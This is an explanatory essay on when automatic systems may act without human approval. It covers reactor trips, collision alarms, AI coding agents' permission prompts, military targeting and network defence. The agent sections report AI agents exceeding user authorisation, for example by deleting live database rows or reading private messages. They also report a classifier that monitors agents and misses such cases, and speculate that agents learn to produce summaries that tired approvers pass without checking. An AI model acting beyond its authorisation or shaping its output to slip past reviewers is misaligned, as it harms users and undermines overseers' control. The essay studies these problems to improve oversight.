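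The voting rule guards against two errors at once. Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. The system misses the emergency only if at least three of the four channels miss it, which has a probability of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

or about four in a million. A false trip needs at least two false votes and has a probability of about 0.06 per cent. A single channel would make each mistake 1 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If there is even a 0.1 per cent chance that one fault disables all four together, the system becomes about 250 times more likely to miss the emergency.

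The Salem plant in New Jersey had such a common fault in February 1983. The sensors and the logic worked, but both trip breakers stuck, and the reactor kept running until an operator tripped it by hand about 30 seconds later. The manual switch worked because it acted on a different part of the breaker from the automatic signal. American regulators later required plants with such breakers to connect the automatic signal to that part too. The operator was a good backup because the decision was simple and the switch did not share the fault.

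A trip doesn't stop all the heat, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and more than 1 per cent an hour later. For a reactor that makes 2,800 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts just after the trip. Safety after a trip still depends on cooling, so automatic systems also start emergency pumps when the reactor loses coolant.

Designers then have to decide how long the plant must stay safe without operator action. When they analyse accidents, they commonly assume that the crew does nothing in the first minutes. Germany's nuclear safety standards set this period at 30 minutes, and many designers elsewhere use the same figure by convention. The American standard on operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8, instead varies the minimum time with the type of event. Such rules give operators time to work out what is happening, but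 don't forbid them to act sooner.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania did act sooner. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped eight seconds after the pumps stopped. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open, so when the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours.

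After two minutes, the emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. They had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, because the steam at the top cushions changes in pressure. So about four and a half minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the others. But the reactor was running short of water. The level in the tank was rising because water was escaping through the valve at the top and steam was forming elsewhere in the system.

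About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence against hurried overrides, but not against having people there, because no automatic system stopped the leak. A person did so after two hours and 22 minutes by shutting a second valve behind the leaking one.

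Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, faced the same stuck valve and also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island had not received them by the time of the accident. Afterwards, American plants installed instruments that show how close the coolant is to boiling. Their procedures now set out the readings that must hold before an operator may reduce emergency cooling, just as set readings trigger the pumps.

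### Two aircraft and a controller

With collision alarms, by contrast, the machine chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. The common version, TCAS II, queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second to learn their distance and height. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the closest approach. At high altitude, it warns the crew of the traffic about 48 seconds before that point and tells them to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it. The systems on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both choose the same direction, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes decides which must change.

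The directions must be opposite so that both manoeuvres add to the separation. The design assumes that a pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates gently, at a quarter of the force of gravity, to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. That moves the aircraft about 217 metres in 35 seconds, so two crews that both obey gain about 430 metres of separation. If one crew does the opposite of its instruction, both aircraft move the same way and gain almost no separation.

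On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying passengers and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was working two stations while a colleague rested, and the control centre's visual conflict warning was off for maintenance.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
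| 50 | Both alarms warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The alarms tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports by radio that it is descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Boeing's crew followed their alarm, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The controller had no display of the alarms' instructions, so he could not know that his own contradicted one of them. German investigators found that the rules on these alarms were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision and the alarm as an additional aid.

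There had been ample warning here too. In January 2001, one of two Japan Airlines jets on a collision course followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of its collision alarm, and the last-second manoeuvre that avoided a collision injured about 100 people. Since 2003, international procedures have required pilots to follow the alarm even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Later versions of the alarm software also reverse an instruction sooner when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

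The two aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their alarms, or if the Tupolev had descended as the controller instructed and the Boeing had stayed level. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed their alarm and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Crews needed to know in advance whether the alarm or the controller had priority, and nobody had settled this clearly for all of them.

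### Conditions for authority given in advance

A narrow function lets people foresee most of the ways an automatic action could go wrong. A relay can only open a breaker, and TCAS can only call for a vertical manoeuvre, so pilots may still refuse one that would fly them into the ground. But a device that measures only its own line can't detect that the grid needs that line to stay in service. Giving every relay a view of the whole grid would address this, though it would also require communication links that can fail and a rule that is much harder to check. After the 2003 blackout, investigators considered schemes that would detect a coming cascade and split the grid in advance. They concluded that these would not have worked that day, partly because no symptom appeared early enough to trigger them.

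The trigger must also measure the condition that the automatic action is meant to respond to. Collision alarms divide distance by closing speed, which approximates the time the pilot has left. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level was a poor guide to how much water the reactor held, and the valve's light showed the command sent to the valve rather than its actual position. On the Sammis-Star line, the relay measured the ratio of voltage to current accurately, but its zone 3 setting treated a heavy load as a fault.

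A component is more likely to have a safe state than the system around it. A disconnected line is safe, and so is a shut-down reactor as long as it has cooling. But a grid shutdown is dangerous for the hospitals and pumps that depend on the grid, and restoring power is slow. POWER reports that Portugal was without power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for 16. An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so TCAS directs the crew to change height briefly, after which they return to their course.

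Systems with spare channels can be tested often. A nuclear plant can take one of four reactor channels out of service for a check while the other three keep protecting the core. But testing each part does not show how the parts behave together, and a whole national grid is almost impossible to test. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that Spain has never fully tested its process for restoring power. The ENTSO-E panel recommended regular tests of black starts, in which power stations restart without outside electricity, according to *The Iberian Outage* (T&D World, 2026).

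A human backup needs to be independent of the machine, just as sensors need to be independent of each other. At Salem the operator had a separate route to the breaker. The crew at Three Mile Island could also act independently, but they relied on a misleading reading and a training rule that did not fit the situation. A person who relies on the same faulty information as the machine, or on worse information, adds little protection.

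### Learning systems in the control room

A relay's behaviour follows from a ratio and a few settings, so an engineer can work out what it will do in any condition. Systems that learn from data are much harder to check. A model with 50 inputs, each with ten possible readings, has 10⁵⁰ input combinations, and testers can try only a tiny sample. A model may also become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data (drift), so a test passed in January is weak evidence of its accuracy in July. If a hundred substations run copies of one model, the copies will probably make the same mistakes, and voting between them gives none of the protection that the four reactor channels give.

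Rare events are a particular difficulty for any authority given in advance. ENTSO-E describes the 2025 blackout as the first in Europe caused by too much voltage, so a model trained on earlier blackouts would have had no example of this kind. The designers of Spain's load shedding had not provided for such an event either. A learning system might still have helped that morning by recognising the early voltage variations as a warning and alerting the operators, which would have required no authority to act.

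The most detailed official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart. It covers computers that control physical equipment such as power plants, dams and water works. The AI systems it describes, whether in use or under consideration, mostly give advice. Predictive models look for early signs of failing equipment, suggest when to maintain it and support operators' decisions, while large language models are used mainly in business offices, on data exported from the plant. At the lowest level of control, though, some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Vendors are also building models into their devices, for instance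 to predict changes in grid frequency. The guidance gives examples without counting installations, so it doesn't show how many operators let AI act by itself.

In voluntary guidance, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can invent plausible but false information. Other AI may also be too unreliable for critical decisions and too slow for equipment with strict timing. CISA advises operators to choose thresholds at which control returns to conventional systems.

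Followed strictly, CISA's advice would leave decisions that are too fast for human approval to fixed devices whose behaviour engineers can calculate, and use AI where people have minutes or hours to consider its suggestions. That division fits the record of relays and reactor trips well. When an AI system fails, CISA allows a return to either traditional automation or manual control, so the choice between them is important. CISA also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in a failure. But even a perfectly skilled operator could have achieved little in the last 24 seconds before the Iberian grid collapsed. For failures that fast, the fallback has to be another automatic system, with settings that people have already checked against the rest of the grid.

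## What happens to approval when it is kept but hurried?

When reviewers can't keep up with requests, organisations often keep the approval step and let each review get shorter. Hurried approval helps only if reviewers refuse dangerous requests more often than safe ones, since a person who refused one request in twenty at random would also stop 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. The overall approval rate can't show whether they do. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, and one who approved without looking would approve 100 per cent.

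### Approving without reading

Much of the recent evidence comes from software developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write and run code for them. Many of these agents ask permission before they run a command, change a file or connect to the internet. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle these requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer objected that reading everything cancels the gain in speed, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 per cent looked harder when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

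Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write often approve the agents' actions with less care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64 per cent of the 203 developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, which is not reliably lower than the 67 per cent among the others. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete a database or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

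Developers who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70 against 43 per cent). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents. The sample was not representative, and both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably make people look more careful than they are.

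Records of behaviour avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined human reviews of code written by AI agents and found that reviewers approved more over time and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments on the code. It attributes this mainly to habituation, in which people stop responding to something they see repeatedly. It argues that reviewers with good reason to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That is not obviously right, since good reason to trust an agent is also good reason to inspect its work less, and the paper accepts that some of the drop may be rational. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found behavioural signs of habituation, but not the decline in the language of reviews that it had predicted.

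Only a test in which somebody knows which requests are dangerous can separate justified trust from inattention.

### A planted command

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, commissioned such a test and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic tested its classifier, an AI model that judges each action in a person's place, on the same commands.

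| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, so they would have been a poor backup for it.

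Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3 per cent of all Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at a similar rate, their answers late in a session depended very little on whether the command was dangerous. Habituation can explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands near the start.

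Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which could explain some of the difference unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

Anthropic also published figures from real use, in which users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people do push back when they can judge a proposal as a whole. But a developer may reject a plan because they wanted something else built, so the comparison is weaker evidence about safety than the results from the planted commands.

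The company then looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and users had chosen which mode to work in, so some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. If the safety system also flags sessions in which the classifier stopped something harmful, those sessions would lower the classifier's percentage.

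### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and published these results as it made the classifier the default for many customers. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which protects against some errors but not against a choice of commands that happens to suit the classifier. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer connected to a company's live systems might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were more obviously dangerous than many real ones.

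The largest gap in the study is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The best available figure comes from an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would be wrongly blocked about twice, and it can usually find another way to proceed. This suggests the classifier was not simply refusing everything, though Anthropic has changed it since that post.

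The same post also reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic says in both posts that people should still review high-stakes changes themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier independently, but on deliberately ambiguous requests and without comparing it to human reviewers.

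In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who decided on every action themselves took about eight seconds over each decision. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and let through 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

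Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They only had to supervise, they faced just 18 prompts, and each prompt stated in plain language what the assistant would do, to whom and for how much. Their results also varied widely between prompts. Only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport, which many people may have welcomed.

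In another group, a model handled the eight most routine actions and left people to review the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. These 44 people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt and approved 46 per cent of the overstepping actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. Removing routine prompts did not by itself make people more sceptical of the rest, at least over a session this short.

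Better information in the prompt might help more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 of those the prompt had not told the user enough to decide. With such prompts, approval may take many minutes, because the person would have to open the program and read it.

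### Permissions that widen

Users who tire of approval prompts can also reduce how many they see. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules such as permission to run any Python program. In practice these rules are almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

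Many people make these choices without carefully deciding to grant the agent authority. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 people questioned before an experiment said they used the "always allow" button simply to make prompts go away. That is a tiny sample, but 80 of the 290 reports above involved users who had approved actions automatically. The choice also stays in effect after the irritation passes. A user who clicks "always allow" for a harmless script on Monday has also approved in advance a dangerous one that the agent tries to run with the same command on Friday.

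The approval rate is also harder to interpret when users write rules for routine commands. Those commands no longer prompt for approval, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and there is less excuse for approving nearly all of them.

More agents make the pressure on human approvers worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists several ways that systems of many interacting agents can fail, including oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

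### Over-trust and lost skill

An approver can read a request with full attention and still accept a machine's error. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Experience reduced this effect, which psychologists call automation bias, but did not eliminate it.

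Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee AI for long enough also lose the abilities that oversight requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in, usually in the hardest cases. Claude Code users who approve code they could once have written themselves are in a similar position.

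There is less evidence of lost skill than of over-trust. The clearest measurement comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that when doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent a few months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

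Mitchell and colleagues add that hurried approval can make later requests harder to judge. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, and a system trained on those approvals may learn to produce more of them. This effect is plausible, but they have not measured it in a deployed agent. If it occurs, the approval rate would rise even if requests were no safer.

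### Approving a missile launch

Over-trust under time pressure had much worse consequences during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed they were the target. They received no identification signal from the jet, probably because its equipment had failed.

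Soldiers decided to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Nobody could have told them that at the time, and waiting would have seemed reckless to a crew who thought a missile was coming towards them.

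On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the accident in *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons. After the first accident, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without a further human order. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer intended only to prepare for a launch, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so the order in effect approved the launch.

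The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, the system was likely to mistake one for a threat eventually, even if such errors were very rare. The crews had trained mainly to recognise threats and had little practice in doubting the system. The board recommended more operator involvement. That alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators were already involved and had almost no information beyond the classification they were supposed to check.

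Journalists have reported that Israeli officers approved strikes in Gaza within seconds. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check would not catch men wrongly marked as militants.

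The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The officers' account rests on anonymous testimony, which outsiders can't verify. But the army's reply describes what the rules require, which doesn't rule out an analyst spending 20 seconds on the examination.

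The Patriot crew had little time because they believed a missile was about to hit them. An officer reviewing a name on a list was under no such threat, and several of those interviewed described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. If their account is right, the army could have allowed more time for each decision by accepting fewer strikes.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts military systems, but it makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI that it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

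- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

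Apart from that case, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each request. A person on the loop with a working stop button could satisfy it. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch, so a firm could give its staff all five abilities on paper but only 20 seconds per case to use them. A regulator might well object that such oversight is not effective, but the article includes no measure of effectiveness.

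*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technical standard meant to fill in such details was still a working draft early in 2026, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The paper classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not one that writes code, so Article 14 would not cover most of the permission prompts that developers approve without reading. The requirements are also not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

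Critics object that rules like this can make a person responsible for a system they don't really control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The law scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies help justify using faulty systems. He proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

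In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since nothing prevented her from watching the road, but Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

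The AI Act places duties on the companies that supply and use a system, not on the individual overseer, so it does not itself cause this shift of blame. Whether an overseer is blamed depends more on employers, prosecutors and courts, who will have a log showing that a particular person clicked "approve".

To find out whether reviewers are really checking what they approve, Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output at intervals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer's score falls, the organisation could allow more time for each review or give the reviewer a break. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it could also use the scores to judge employees' performance, and reviewers would then be blamed for a workload that nobody could have handled.

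## Should AI defend computer networks without asking?

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password, logs in to a laptop and starts looking for the company's servers. A program that notices this can block the intruder's traffic, isolate the laptop from the rest of the network or disable the stolen account. If the intruder got in through a software flaw, the program can write and install a patch (a code change that fixes the flaw). It could also attack the computers the intruder is using. These actions differ widely in how urgent they are and how much harm a mistake does, so a company can allow some without approval and forbid others.

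| Action | Time available | Cost of a mistake | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Seconds in a flood or a fast-spreading attack | Customers or partners lose access | Yes, at once, but not the lost business |
| Isolating a machine | Seconds to about half an hour | Work on that machine stops | Usually within minutes |
| Revoking an account | Minutes | One person, or every program that uses the account, loses access | Usually, though restoring many accounts takes days |
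| Writing a patch | Hours to weeks | Reviewers waste time | Yes, since nothing has changed yet |
| Installing a patch | Hours to weeks, or none if attackers come first | Machines crash, or a flaw remains that everyone thinks is fixed | Only if the machine still starts |
| Striking back | Days or longer | Damage to a bystander, legal liability, escalation | Often not |

### How fast intruders move

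The time available for the first three actions depends on how fast the intruder moves. The most quoted figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), a security company whose software monitors its customers' computers. It reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another, an interval known as breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data started leaving the network within four minutes of entry. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies that breakout time fell by 40 per cent, from 48 minutes in 2024.

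CrowdStrike sells products that it promises will speed up response, and it didn't explain its method in the announcement. The average can cover only intrusions that the company observed and in which the intruder reached a second machine. It also doesn't show how many intrusions are too fast for a person. Ten breakouts of 29 minutes have this average, but nine of 32 minutes and one of 27 seconds have roughly the same one. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told reporters that defenders "have to deal with potential breach every 30 seconds", according to CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, a trade article. But 27 seconds was the length of one breakout, not the time between intrusions.

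If an intruder takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine, there can be time for a person to approve each response. If software needs five minutes to detect the intruder and one to isolate the machine, the person has 23 minutes to answer, which is enough for an analyst at a desk but perhaps not for one asleep at home. If the intruder takes 27 seconds, nobody can answer in time. Even then, a late response can prevent much of the loss, because the intruder usually still has to find valuable data and copy or encrypt it, but defenders will have to isolate more machines.

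### From disclosure to exploitation

The time available for patching depends on how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation, counting only flaws that it knows attackers exploited. This average fell from 63 days for 2018–19 to 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Mandiant left 15 outliers out of the 2023 figure, and including them would have raised it to 47 days. The last fall therefore depends heavily on excluding those cases.

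Counts are less sensitive to outliers. Mandiant found 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first exploited after a patch was released. They exploited five of them within a day of the release, 12 within a week and 23 within a month. VulnCheck, another security firm, counted 159 flaws newly reported in public as exploited in the first quarter of 2025. Attackers had used 28 per cent of them within a day of the flaw entering the public catalogue. CrowdStrike says that attackers exploited 42 per cent of vulnerabilities before disclosure. It presumably means 42 per cent of the exploited flaws it tracked, since attackers never use most published flaws.

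These companies count different flaws and measure time from different events, so their figures don't show a trend when taken together. They agree that some attacks come within a day of a flaw's publication and that many come before it. Faster patching can't stop an attack that comes before defenders know of the flaw. They can only make such attacks harder in advance, or detect and contain them.

AI may shorten the interval further, because attackers can learn where to look from a published description. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent exploited most of a set of known flaws when it had their descriptions, but only a small fraction without them. The agent ran on GPT-4, and newer models probably need less help. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, Schneier on Security, October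 2025) mentions researchers who quickly reproduced hundreds of flaws from public information alone.

### Fast attacks before AI

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attacks have been automatic for decades and that defenders don't need AI to stop them. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every machine it could infect within ten minutes. Hutchins adds that large language models are slow, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

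At the Slammer worm's rate of spread, infections grow about 130-fold in a minute, so human approval was already too slow for some attacks in 2003. But Microsoft had released patches for the flaws involved, six months before Slammer and two months before WannaCry. The most important decision was whether to install these patches, and many organisations didn't install them despite having plenty of time.

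*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, agrees with Hutchins's conclusions and lists the basic defences. Organisations can divide a network into segments so that an intruder on one machine can't reach the rest. They can change passwords and other credentials often, give each machine a different administrator password and keep stored login secrets where malicious programs can't read them. The list also includes automatic quarantine, which isolates a suspicious machine without asking anyone. Hutchins's objection to the need for AI therefore doesn't weaken the case for automatic action. A fixed rule, as predictable as a relay's, can isolate a laptop that suddenly tries to contact thousands of others.

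flyingpenguin is much more critical on the evidence about attackers. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times but rejects its claim, in the same announcement, that attackers using AI increased their activity by 89 per cent. He bases his view that few criminals use generative AI on years of access to their systems, which outsiders can't check. The post also describes an amateur in Addis Ababa who breached at least 14 companies with commercial AI tools and simple typed instructions. This case suggests that AI lets more people attack, which raises the number of intrusions a security team must handle even if none is faster.

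Breakout times also began falling before most criminals could have used generative AI. CrowdStrike's average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. The average then fell to 62 minutes in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. AI may have contributed to the later falls, but better ordinary tools could also have caused them.

The case for using AI is stronger where a fixed rule can't tell an attack from normal work. CrowdStrike says that intruders now often move through trusted accounts and cloud services and blend in with ordinary activity. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and opens files one at a time breaks no simple rule. A model might notice that someone using an accountant's login is opening files the accountant never opened before, but the accountant may just have a new task. So AI is most likely to cut off an innocent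 person in the same cases where it is most needed.

### Blocking, isolating and revoking

A mistaken block does limited harm if it ends by itself. Ghanem would let an automated system block a source of traffic without approval if the block expires automatically and the system stays within limits on how much it may block. The system could isolate a computer that runs live services only if someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person would have to approve each isolation. People set these limits in advance, as they do for a relay or a reactor trip.

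The companies CRN interviewed, many of which sell automation, want security teams to accept more of it. Paul Nguyen, who runs a security start-up, says teams hesitate because people fear losing their jobs if they cut off the chief executive's email. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, proposes automating the response to known threats and leaving new ones to people. This reduces the number of alerts people must handle, since most concern familiar attacks. It helps less with speed, because a new attack can also spread in under a minute.

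False alarms can easily outnumber real intrusions. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 each day, causing one mistaken isolation a day. If the company suffers five real intrusions a year and the detector catches them all, almost 99 per cent of its isolations are mistakes. The company may still think this worthwhile for laptops, whose users lose half an hour. It would be unacceptable for a server that holds a hospital's test results, because reconnecting the server does not undo a delayed treatment.

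The same distinction applies to accounts. An employee who loses access can call the help desk, but revoking an account that programs use to log in to one another might stop the payroll. A program that revokes administrators' accounts could lock out the people who would correct its mistake. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency administrator account that is exempt from automatic rules.

### Provoking a shutdown

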